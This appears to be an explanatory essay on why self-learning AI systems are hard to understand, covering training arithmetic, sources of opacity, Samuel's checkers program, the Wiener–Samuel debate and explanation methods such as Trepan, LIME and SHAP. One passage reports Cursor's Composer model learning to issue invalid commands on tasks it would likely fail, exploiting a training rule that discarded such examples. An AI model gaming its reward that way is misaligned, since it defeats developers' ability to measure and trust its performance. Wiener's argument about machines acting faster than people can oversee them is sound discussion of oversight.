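# Why AI systems that teach and correct themselves are hard to understand, and whether they can ever be fully explained

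## What self-learning and self-correcting systems are, and what it would take to understand one

A self-learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour by adjusting numbers in response to data or results, rather than by following rules a programmer wrote. The numbers are called weights, and adjusting them is called training. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way, as do many spam filters and the tools that suggest the next line of code to programmers.

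Engineers write the training procedure in ordinary code, every line of which they can inspect, but they don't write the behaviour that results. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, explains that developers choose the type of system, the learning algorithm and the material it learns from. They do not typically choose the final values of the weights, and to that extent they do not decide how the system solves its problem. Zednik also sees an advantage in this, because training often finds solutions too subtle or unintuitive for a person to have thought of. But the developers may not know exactly what they have made, as Alan Turing had already observed of learning machines in 1950. People still disagree about whether that ignorance is temporary.

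### One training step by hand

The smallest self-learning system has a single weight, w, and predicts w times its input, x. Suppose w starts at 0.5 and the only training example has an input of 2 and a right answer of 3. The model predicts 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is 2 too low.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the prediction is. A common choice is half the squared error, ½(wx − 3)², where the half simply cancels a 2 that appears when calculating the gradient. The gradient is the rate at which this measure changes as w rises. It equals the error times the input, which here is (1 − 3) × 2 = −4. The minus sign means that raising w reduces the squared error. The update rule subtracts the gradient times a step size, here 0.1, so w moves from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and the prediction moves from 1 to 1.8.

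A second step takes w to 1.14 and the prediction to 2.28. Each step removes 40% of the remaining error, so w approaches 1.5. That number appears nowhere in the program. It results from applying the programmer's update rule to the example.

If we add a second example, in which the input 1 should give the answer 1, no value of w fits both, since the first example needs 1.5 and the second needs 1. Training on the two together settles at 1.4, which is slightly wrong for each. That value depends on both examples, so it can't be attributed to either one alone. The order of the data can also affect the result. If training starts again from 0.5 and takes one step on the first example and then one on the second, w ends at 0.91. In the reverse order, it ends at 0.93.

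### What changes with billions of weights

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, has billions of weights, which training adjusts repeatedly in small steps using an enormous body of text. Each step uses much the same arithmetic as in a smaller model, but every weight is shaped by nearly all the data, and its value means little apart from the others. For example, a model with two weights that predicts a × b × x behaves identically with a = 1 and b = 1.5 as with a = 3 and b = 0.5, so you can't work out what the model does from a alone.

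The weights in a real network also interact nonlinearly, so Zednik thinks it is almost impossible to follow how an input becomes an output, even when every value is known. Networks often form representations of abstract properties that do not correspond to individual weights. In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) gives the example that if unit number 456 of a network holds the value 0.42, we cannot tell what the 0.42 stands for.

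In reinforcement learning, a system has no right answers to copy. It tries actions, and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earned a higher score, or reward. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a small example from Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. They wanted their model to show a code suggestion only if the user had at least a 25% chance of accepting it. So an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, which is positive exactly when p is above 0.25. They wrote every part of the actual reward, which is more complicated, but they "leave up to the optimizer" how the model comes to judge whether a user will accept a suggestion.

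Even people who wrote a training procedure, and know all of it, can be surprised by what a model learns from it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training Cursor's coding model, Composer, which works by issuing commands to other software. Their procedure threw away any example containing an invalid command, so the model was penalised for failing a task unless the attempt included one. Training therefore pushed Composer towards issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

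### Three kinds of self-correction

People use "self-correction" to mean three different things. During training, it means the step worked through above, in which an error changes the weights. While a finished model is answering a question, it means revising a draft. The model produces some text, which becomes part of its input, and then produces a better version. The weights don't change. After release, it means a lasting change to the weights or program code of the system in use.

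People easily mistake a model's revision of a draft for learning. A research digest from S&P Global (2026) notes that when people say a deployed model is learning, it is usually responding to the instructions and context it has been given, with no update to the underlying model. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) explains that a chatbot that recalls a user's name is likewise looking it up. Whether information is held in memory or in the weights matters in practice because an operator can delete a harmful document from a model's memory, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from its weights.

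Industry usage makes the distinction even less clear. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* uses "continual learning" for systems that store memories, systems that rewrite their own instructions, and systems whose weights change. Only the last kind changes the network itself.

### Do released models still have fixed weights?

Developers usually train an AI model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it, according to a January 2026 account by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They may collect feedback from users, but they put it into a new version, which they test before release. The best direct statements of this date from early 2026. For the newest models, it is partly an inference from the fact that the big developers still release numbered versions.

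There are reasons for the habit besides caution. A network that learns new things tends to overwrite old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and the overwritten material could include its safety training. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the standard solution is to retrain the model on everything it had already learned plus the new material, which is slow and expensive. Research into alternatives is active but unsettled. S&P Global points to an Nvidia technique that updates weights while the model reads. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes experiments that wrote invented facts into small language models and then tracked each fact through twenty to a hundred later writes. Training on a bare statement of a fact mostly taught the models to recite it. Training on varied restatements cut the gap between reciting a fact and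 using it from 27.4 points to 5.4. The paper leaves open whether facts can keep accumulating this way.

The clearest commercial exception is Composer. Jackson and colleagues gather billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turn the users' reactions into rewards, and use these to adjust all the model's weights. They then run a set of tests and release the result, as often as every five hours. This is still the old sequence, only faster, because each version passes its tests before users get it. But people have less time to study each version before the next one replaces it.

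### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the elements that matter for explaining it. Zednik adopts this definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who proposed it in 2009. Under this definition, the same program can be clear to its author and opaque to the person whose loan it turns down.

In 2016 Jenna Burrell separated three sources of opacity that earlier writers had tended to treat as one. John Danaher's blog post *What's happening inside the black box?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016) discusses them. One is secrecy. A company hides its method because the method is valuable, or because people who knew it could game it. Danaher thinks secrecy should be the easiest to address, at least in theory, because laws that protect secrets can change and independent auditors can inspect a system on the public's behalf.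 Another is lack of technical training, since most people could not read the code even if a company published all of it. Education helps here, and so do journalists who can explain the code in plain language.

Burrell's remaining source of opacity is the scale and form of machine learning itself, which a new law or a programming course would not remove. The system adjusts its own rules using perhaps billions of examples, each with thousands of properties, and the resulting rules are not designed for people to read. Burrell describes this as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning", a description that *Data over dialogue* (2025) takes up in a discussion of medical AI.

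The distinction matters because a remedy for one source of opacity does nothing for another. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies this point to AI regulation and adds further sources, such as strategic behaviour by the regulated system. Secrecy and lack of technical training explain why outsiders do not understand a system, but only its scale and form can explain why its own makers do not.

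### Levels of understanding

"Understanding" a self-learning system can mean, in roughly increasing order of difficulty, knowing the training procedure, reading the weights, predicting behaviour, giving the reasons for one decision, or fully deconstructing the system. These hardly differ for the one-weight model. Anyone who knows that w is 0.9 can predict that the output for x = 5 is 4.5 and explain why, and has nothing left to take apart. In a large network, someone can achieve some of these kinds of understanding without the others.

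Developers know the training procedure but, as the broken commands at Cursor show, they may still understand little about the system it produces. Henry (2026), a self-described armchair researcher, points out in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* that the term "black box" confuses being unable to look inside a system with not yet fully understanding what is there. A user who can only exchange text with a model cannot look inside it, but anyone with the weights can inspect the network layer by layer.

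How much the inspection reveals depends on the network. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified which game a small network had learned to play, just from its weights. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) argues that a good human researcher could have done it too. The network's inputs corresponded directly to squares on the game's grid and had labels such as "moving objects". A few lines of code can therefore turn the first layer of weights into a heat map that shows the maze of Pac-Man, but deep inside a language model there are no such labels to work from.

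One proposed test of whether people can predict a model is whether they can easily work out its output for a given input. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, prefer an easier test, which is whether a person can say how the output would change if some feature of the input changed. A program that rates film reviews by adding up a score for each word passes this easier test, even with thousands of words, because each word's score shows how the rating would change if that word were removed. People can also make some predictions without looking inside a model. With enough testing, they can forecast what it does on inputs like the ones they tested, but they can only guess about other inputs.

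A rejected loan applicant wants the reasons for one decision. Weld and Bansal stress that such questions contain a hidden contrast. Someone who asks why a program labelled a picture "indigo bunting" may mean "and not a chickadee", in which case the colour blue is a good answer. If they mean "and not a pair of trousers", a good answer is the wings and beak. Weld and Bansal also report psychological findings that people prefer a simple explanation to a compound one even when the compound one is more probable, and that merely attaching an explanation to a claim makes people more inclined to believe it. These findings are a reason to be wary of judging explanations by how satisfying they are, because a plausible explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match what the system actually computes.

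Full deconstruction means breaking the system into parts whose roles are known and that together account for everything it does. Researchers pursue it by looking for circuits, groups of connected units that together carry out an identifiable step. A printout of every multiplication would leave nothing out, but it would not qualify because it would be too large to be useful, like the map in Borges's story, retold by Demichelis, that is the same size as the empire.

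### How strong the claim is

Experts who say that nobody understands these systems may mean only that nobody understands them yet. This is the weakest version of the claim and the best supported. Beisbart (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, says that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI applications give certain outputs, or why some models do so well on new data. Henry compares this to a worm with 302 nerve cells. Biologists have had the worm's complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does, but nobody concludes that the worm is beyond understanding.

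A stronger claim is that people cannot understand such a system in practice, or cannot do so in time. Humphreys used the term "essential opacity" for systems whose relevant elements a given person cannot know, but Zednik points out that Humphreys meant a practical impossibility, which depends on time, money and computing power. Better tools can reduce this opacity, but faster changes to the system can increase it again. If an explanation of Composer took a month to produce, Cursor could have replaced the model more than 140 times by then.

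The strongest claim is that full understanding is impossible even in principle. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) holds that machine learning will often bring opacity in principle, because the systems form their own models of patterns in the data. That seems too quick, since the one-weight model also found its own value and anyone can explain it. Demichelis goes further and calls the hope of complete explanation vain. Part of the case is that a useful explanation must contain less than the thing explained. This is true, but it applies equally to simple machines such as bicycles. The more interesting part draws on Wittgenstein and Quine. People cannot state the rules by which they call one thing a cat and another a wolf, and there is no statable rule to extract from a network that learns such categories from examples either.

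How far this argument goes depends on what counts as an explanation. If an explanation has to be a short, exact rule in human words, Demichelis may well be right about image recognition, and about human beings too. If it can be an account of the parts and what each contributes, the argument does not rule it out, because the network's arithmetic is exact even where our words for animals are vague. Anyone who claims that explanation is impossible in principle therefore has to specify which systems they mean and what would count as explaining one.

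## 1950 to 1976: the first learning programs and the first dispute over understanding them

In 1950, people wrote computer programs one instruction at a time. Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, estimated that a program that could pass for a person in a typed conversation might need a billion binary digits. Sixty programmers working at his own rate of about a thousand digits a day would take fifty years to write it. He proposed instead writing a much simpler program, something like a child's mind, and teaching it. A reward would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment would make it less likely. He had already taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

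Turing expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but still able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. Similarly, parents can be fairly sure how a child who has learned to add will answer 7 + 5 without knowing what happens in the child's brain. Turing contrasted teaching with ordinary programming, in which the programmer tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Teaching saves labour because nobody has to write the finished program, but this also means the program can exist without anyone having understood it.

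Turing thought computers were still predictable in principle. A computer moves from one definite state to another, so anyone who knows its starting state, its inputs and its table of transitions can work out everything it will do. Turing gave the table for a wheel with three positions, but the computer then running at Manchester had about 2 to the power 165,000 states. He had written a short program for it that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its response to an untried number.

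Turing also explained how a machine can learn even though its rules should already describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He said those rules stay fixed, and learning changes only lesser rules, which hold for a while. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, which stays the same while Congress passes and repeals laws. In the one-weight model, the instruction to subtract the gradient times the step size is like the constitution, and the current value of w is like a law. Someone who knows the instruction still has to look up the current value of w.

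### How Samuel's checkers program learned

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a checkers program running in 1952. By 1955 he had a version that learned, and he demonstrated it on television in 1956. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than the person who wrote its program.

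No computer could play out every possible game. Samuel put the number of choices at about 10⁴⁰, which would take 10²¹ centuries even at three choices per billionth of a second. So the program looked ahead a limited number of moves, usually at least three, and further if a capture was pending. It scored the position at the end of each line of play, then worked backwards, assuming the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the machine. For example, one move might allow replies that lead to scores of 5 and −3, and another might allow replies that lead to 1 and 2. The first move is then worth −3 and the second 1, so the program plays the second.

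The score was a weighted sum:

score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f compares the two sides on one feature of the board, such as how many squares a side can move to or how many kings it has in the centre. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve. After each move, it added one to a count for the least useful of the 16, and a feature whose count got high enough went to the back of the reserve list. Samuel fixed the piece advantage term himself, and the program could not change it through learning.

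To adjust the weights, the program had to estimate the error in its scores without being given the correct ones. Samuel assumed that a score based on looking further ahead was more reliable. The program saved its score for a position and, on its next turn, compared it with the score it got by looking ahead from the new position. If the score had risen from 10 to 16, for example, the program had probably undervalued the earlier position, and the features that counted in that position's favour needed more weight.

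The program adjusted its weights indirectly. For each feature it kept a number between −1 and 1, which recorded how often the feature had pointed the same way as the correction. After an agreement this number moved 1/N of the way towards 1, and after a disagreement it moved 1/N of the way towards −1. N started at 16 and rose to 256, so each later game counted for less. With N at 16, a feature at 0.40 would go up to 0.4375 or down to 0.3125. The program then converted these numbers into weights using powers of two, so a moderate difference between two numbers became a very large difference between their weights.

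The program did most of this while playing against itself. One copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move, while another, Beta, kept the same weights throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case Alpha was stuck with weights that no small change could improve.

Samuel's first series of 28 games was erratic, and at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. He made the program slower to bring in new features and less easily fooled by an opponent's bad moves, and the second series was much steadier. After 13 or 14 games of that series, the program had identified many weights that started with the wrong sign. People who played against the program in the first series came to describe it as a better-than-average player. Samuel later described himself as not a very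 good checkers player, so beating him was easier than it sounds.

He could also read what it had learned. The weights he printed after 42 games show that the program had learned to score kings in the centre highly (2¹⁶) and to count men far up the board slightly against their owner (−2⁸). But the largest weight, −2¹⁸, went to a yes-or-no combination of mobility and control of the centre, which is harder to put into words. The weights explain only the score of a position. To explain a move, someone would also have to go through the tree of positions the program searched to choose it.

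### What the signature tables gained and what they cost

A weighted sum cannot express that control of the centre is worth more to a player whose back row is safe, because each feature adds the same amount whatever else is on the board. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) described a replacement called signature tables, which Samuel based on a proposal by Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT.

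In one arrangement, Samuel divided 27 features into nine groups of three. Within each group, one feature can take 3 values, another 5 and the third 7, so each group has a table with a value for each of the 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 combinations. The program looks up the value, rounds it to one of five levels and passes it to a second layer of three tables. Each of these combines three results, so it has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 entries, and its output is one of seven levels. The program then uses the three outputs to look up the score in a final table of 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 entries. Together, the tables have 945 + 375 + 343 = 1,663 entries. Samuel used a separate set of tables for each of six phases of the game, which made nearly 10,000 entries in all. The weighted sum he had used against the world champion, Walter Hellman, had about 20 coefficients for each phase.

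Samuel trained both methods on recorded games between masters. When a combination of features appeared in the master's chosen move, its table entry gained one point in favour for each rejected move. When it appeared in a rejected move, the entry gained one point against. The entry's value was its points in favour minus its points against, divided by the total number of points. An entry with 8 points in favour and 4 against would have the value 4/12, or about 0.33.

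Samuel compared the methods by counting the available moves that the program rated below the master's move, subtracting the number it rated as high or higher, and dividing by the total. The weighted sum reached 0.26 after about 50,000 moves and stayed there. The tables reached 0.48 after about 175,000. The sum therefore ranked the master's move above 63% of the alternatives and the tables ranked it above 74%, both with almost no looking ahead.

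With the tables, each number no longer had a separate meaning. In the sum, a reader can find the coefficient for guarding the back row, which is 0.33 in the opening, and see what a guarded back row adds to the score. The tables have no such number, because the effect of guarding the back row depends on the other features in its group, and then on the results from other groups. Those intermediate results are unnamed levels from one to five or one to seven. Some combinations never occurred in 100,000 positions, so the program estimated their entries from neighbouring ones.

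Samuel wanted to improve the program's play, but one of his experiments also bears on how well people could understand it. He grouped related features in the hope that each group would correspond to a strategy a player would recognise. He then had the program double the weight of its strongest and weakest groups so that it would stick to a plan. The results were disappointing, and he gave up the  experiment for the time being, blaming the way he had grouped the features. He never showed that the groups had a recognisable meaning, though the disappointing results are only weak evidence that they had none.

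Even so, anyone with the printout could look up every entry in the tables, and a patient person could read the 1,663 entries for one phase of the game in a day. Explaining what the entries meant as a whole would be much harder. Human experts were not much easier to understand. Samuel consulted some of the best players in the world and found them unable to put their knowledge into words.

The gain in play did not last either. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel wrote that his hopes for the tables "were never realized". Even players who were not masters found some of the program's basic limitations and led it into positions it played very badly. The 0.48 had measured agreement with masters in the kinds of position masters reach, so it did not reflect this weakness.

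### Wiener's argument that understanding comes too late

Samuel's program also started an argument. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Many people concluded from this belief that a machine must always remain under human control.

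Wiener began by conceding that people may well be able to understand, "sooner or later", the behaviour of any machine they can make. But nothing guarantees that they will understand it before it has finished its work, or within any given number of years or generations. If the machine works faster than people can follow, their criticism may come after the damage is done. He concluded that understanding has to keep pace with performance. Of the three versions of the claim that nobody understands these systems, this is the middle one in strength. It concerns what people can find out in time, so it would still hold even if every machine were proved explicable in principle.

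Wiener thought an off switch was not enough, because people also need to know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because the muscles send back no signals about the body's position. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He argued that if people can't interfere effectively once a machine has started, they had better be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want.

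His main evidence was checkers programs that learned. He wrote that they could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours, which is longer than Samuel's own figure. He thought they showed originality even in how they weighted their strategy, and had escaped "from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

Samuel's checkers program was a poor example for Wiener's purpose, because it was about as legible as a learning machine can be. Samuel could stop it, print its weights and restore earlier ones by hand. It chose moves and weights he had not foreseen, but a surprising move in checkers does no irreversible harm. Wiener's argument applies only to a machine whose actions matter and can do harm before people understand how it works. The actions of the machine in the bottle factory do matter, but the owner could protect himself with a simple limit on stock,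 without knowing how the machine plans production. The argument is strongest when people cannot say in advance what such a limit should be.

### Samuel's refutation, and which points each man won

Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960. In the lines quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denied that a machine is a genie or has a will. He wrote that, barring the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that the intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

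Samuel had the better argument about intentions, and his own program is good evidence. He had fixed the sign of the piece advantage, so the program played to capture pieces and avoid losing them. Samuel noted that with the sign reversed, it would only learn to play give-away checkers better and better. Nothing it learned could change the goal. Wiener's talk of machines dominating people goes beyond anything he showed about a machine that adjusts 16 weights.

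But Samuel's lines about will and magic do not answer Wiener's argument about time, which does not need the machine to have a will. The bottle factory ruins its owner by doing exactly what he asked. Wiener was also right about Samuel's principle that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. Even if the principle is true, the person who put it in may not know what will come out. Turing had already called it a fallacy to assume that a mind that has a fact immediately has all its consequences too, and he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to it. Samuel put in the rules, the features and the learning procedure, and his program still found that many of its weights had the wrong sign.

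Samuel also allowed a possible exception in his reply for "neural nets", collections of simple devices with random connections that people would train by reward and punishment. Nobody would know the connections, so the nets might behave unpredictably and therefore be dangerous. He thought the nets of his time were too small to be a threat, and he had decided against using them for checkers because he thought practical ones were a long way off. So he defended learning machines whose parts he had chosen himself, but left open whether neural nets, the kind people use today, could be dangerous.

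He continued to disagree with Wiener. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981) still wrote that Wiener's 1960 article showed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and thought events had largely proved those fears unjustified.

### Weizenbaum and programs that never learned

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, took Wiener's side in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He thought that what Wiener had described as possible had already happened in large programs that people had written by hand. Teams build such programs over many years and patch them whenever something goes wrong. The original programmers move on, and eventually nobody knows the whole program or dares to change much of it, although organisations depend on its decisions.

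If Weizenbaum was right, a system can become incomprehensible without learning. Samuel's first program is a small piece of evidence for his view. It had about 6,800 handwritten instructions and only 16 learned weights, so the learned part would have been the easiest to read.

With a learning program, there may never have been any understanding to lose. Somebody wrote each line of a neglected payroll program for a reason, and with enough time and money a new team can often recover that reason from old documents or by asking the programmer. But no one had a reason for giving an entry in a signature table the value 0.33. A researcher could trace which master games raised the number and which lowered it, but a player might still learn nothing about checkers from that history.

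Learning also removes a limit on how large a program can get. A handwritten program can grow only as fast as people can write it, so at least one person has thought about each part. Samuel's tables filled up in runs of about ten hours on an IBM computer, and nobody had to think about any particular entry.

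## 1989 to 2019: neural networks, simpler stand-in models and the question of who is responsible

In *ALVINN* (1988), Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University reported that a small neural network could steer a van along real roads under certain conditions. The network took in pictures of the road and produced a steering direction. Samuel had thought neural nets were a long way from this kind of practical use.

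Pomerleau (1992) explains how a later version worked in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*. Software shrank each camera picture to 30 by 32 brightness values. Four hidden units, in the middle of the network, each multiplied all 960 values by its own weights and added the results. Their outputs went to 30 further units, which stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. In the lecture slides *ALVINN*, Waibel counts 3,994 weights in all.

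A person drove for about four minutes to train the network, while the training procedure adjusted its weights to bring its steering closer to the driver's. A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so this driving alone would have given no examples of how to recover from a mistake. Pomerleau's software therefore made 14 shifted and rotated copies of each picture, to imitate the view from a badly placed vehicle, and calculated the right steering for each copy.

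### What Pomerleau learned from a bridge

After training on two miles of a four-lane highway, one network drove for about four miles by itself. Then it swerved at a bridge, and the safety driver had to take the wheel. Grass had lined the left side of the road throughout the training stretch. The network had learned to steer by how much grass the camera saw, because more grass meant the vehicle was further left and needed to turn more to the right. On the bridge, a concrete barrier replaced the grass.

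Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) recounts that Pomerleau discovered the problem only after testing the network extensively on different images. The thesis shows that he also examined the network's weights. Pomerleau ran the network on 180 highway pictures and found that its average steering error more than doubled on the 32 with a guardrail on the left. This showed that guardrails upset the steering but not what the network normally relied on, so he displayed the weights as pictures. The weights from the upper corners, where the grass appeared, were large, and the centre and bottom of the image had little influence.

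Pomerleau first tried to fix this by adding random speckle to the training pictures, but the steering got worse because the speckle hid the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass visible. He then altered three-quarters of the pictures by adding or removing larger shapes, such as one resembling a passing car, mostly near the upper corners. The retrained network crossed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles, until the road changed width, which the altered pictures had not prepared it for.

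Testing how a network responds to inputs can also reveal faults that are hard to see in its weights. Pomerleau trained one network on a road with no left turns, and its weights looked normal. But when he moved the road gradually across a series of test images, the network suppressed the correct answer whenever it was a left turn. This method worked because a road's position and direction can vary smoothly, and he warned that useful dimensions to vary might be harder to find in tasks such as speech recognition.

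He concluded that neural networks "are not just black boxes", and he explained most of what his own did. But in a network with only four hidden units, he could not explain some large weights along one edge of the picture.

### Trepan: growing a tree from a network's answers

Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, of the University of Wisconsin, automated this kind of questioning with a program called Trepan. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes how Trepan treats the network purely as a source of answers and builds a decision tree that imitates it. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions that ends in a verdict, such as "heart disease" or "no heart disease". The tree Trepan builds is a stand-in model, a simpler model that people fit to an opaque one and read in its place.

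Programs that grow trees directly from data run short of examples near the bottom, because each question divides the remaining cases. Trepan can generate more by drawing random values for each feature, consistent with the answers higher up the tree, and labelling each new case with the network's output. It considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing a question. Some questions test whether a patient, for example, meets at least two of three conditions.

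Trepan extends the tree where it has most to gain in agreement with the network. It scores each branch as

(share of cases that reach the branch) × (1 − share of those cases on which tree and network agree)

If 30% of cases reach a branch and the tree and network disagree on 20% of them, the branch scores 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A branch that 10% of cases reach, with 50% disagreement, scores 0.05 and comes later. Craven and Shavlik stopped each tree at 15 questions to keep it readable.

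They tested Trepan on four tasks, comparing its trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that learned from the data alone. Fidelity is the share of new cases on which the tree and the network gave the same answer.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | Trepan tree accuracy | Trepan's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Recognising promoters (DNA switches) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
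| Finding protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Predicting a politician's party from votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The Trepan trees had only 9 to 12 questions on average, and they were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task. On protein-coding DNA, C4.5 used 155 questions and did slightly worse than Trepan did with 10. A tree learned from a network can therefore be more accurate than one learned directly from the network's training data.

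The trees are less impressive as explanations. On the promoter task, the tree and the network disagreed in 14.3% of cases. Since there are only two possible answers, either the tree or the network was right each time, and the accuracy figures imply that it was the tree in about 5.7% of all cases. In those cases, the tree gives a good reason for an answer the network did not give. Even perfect agreement on the tested cases would not show that the two reached their answers in the same way.

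### LIME and SHAP: explaining one decision at a time

Later methods imitated a model's behaviour around a single decision rather than the whole model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a stand-in model to the original model's outputs on inputs similar to the one being explained. To explain why a program put a message in a certain category, LIME makes thousands of copies of the message with different words missing and records the program's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum to those outputs, using only a few words and giving more importance to copies that closely resemble the original. The words with the largest weights are the explanation.

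Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that classified internet posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The program was 94% accurate on posts it had not seen. The explanation for one post listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Like Pomerleau's grass, the word was a reliable clue in the training data but would have been useless elsewhere.

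LIME has limits, some of which its inventors pointed out. If the program's behaviour is too irregular even close to the example, no weighted sum will describe it faithfully. If a program calls a picture "retro" because of its sepia tint, LIME cannot explain this by covering up patches of the picture. LIME also relies on random samples, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the resulting uncertainty.

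Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit for one prediction among the features. Suppose a lender's model gives an average score of 50. Knowing only an applicant's income raises the expected score to 60, knowing only her age raises it to 54, and knowing both raises it to 74. Income adds 10 points if we learn it first and 20 if we learn it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 15. Age adds 4 points if we learn it first and 14 if we learn it second, so its value is 9. The two values add up to the full 24-point rise.

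With 46 features, there are about 70 trillion combinations to consider. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) explains that SHAP therefore approximates the values, for instance by assuming that the features are independent. This assumption does not hold for income and age. Researchers have since proved more general limits on what people can learn from such scores.

### The model that learned asthma was good for you

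In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one set of patients they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method based on a weighted sum. The score is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

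Another program in the project learned readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was effective enough to lower their risk. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients that care.

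The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing, and they knew several ways to correct it. They still decided not to use the networks on patients, because they could not tell what else needed correcting. The networks might also have learned that pregnancy was protective, for example, if pregnant women had received special care. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct that by changing the weight for asthma.

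Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a more flexible readable model:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₄₆ + 10 terms for pairs of features

Each f is a curve that a doctor can look at. The curve for body temperature rises by at least one point at temperatures above 41.5°C, which more than doubles the odds of death. The model scored 0.858 on 4,352 patients it had not trained on, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural networks had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the same data, so the readable model performed roughly as well as they did.

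The readable model showed the asthma error again, along with similar errors for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* notes that the readable rules of the 1990s had missed the chest pain pattern, although the researchers believe the neural networks had learned it. A readable model therefore shows what it has learned, but gives only indirect evidence of what a different model has learned from the same data.

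Doctors found the asthma error because the model gave asthma a separate term and they knew enough medicine to see that the term was wrong. Someone could also have found it without looking inside the network, by changing "asthma: no" to "asthma: yes" in a patient's record and watching the network's prediction fall, but only if they had thought to test asthma. A neural network can also combine features in ways that tests of single features would not reveal. There are 1,035 possible pairs among 46 features and 15,180 groups of three. The readable model used ten pairs and no larger groups, so a doctor could check them all.

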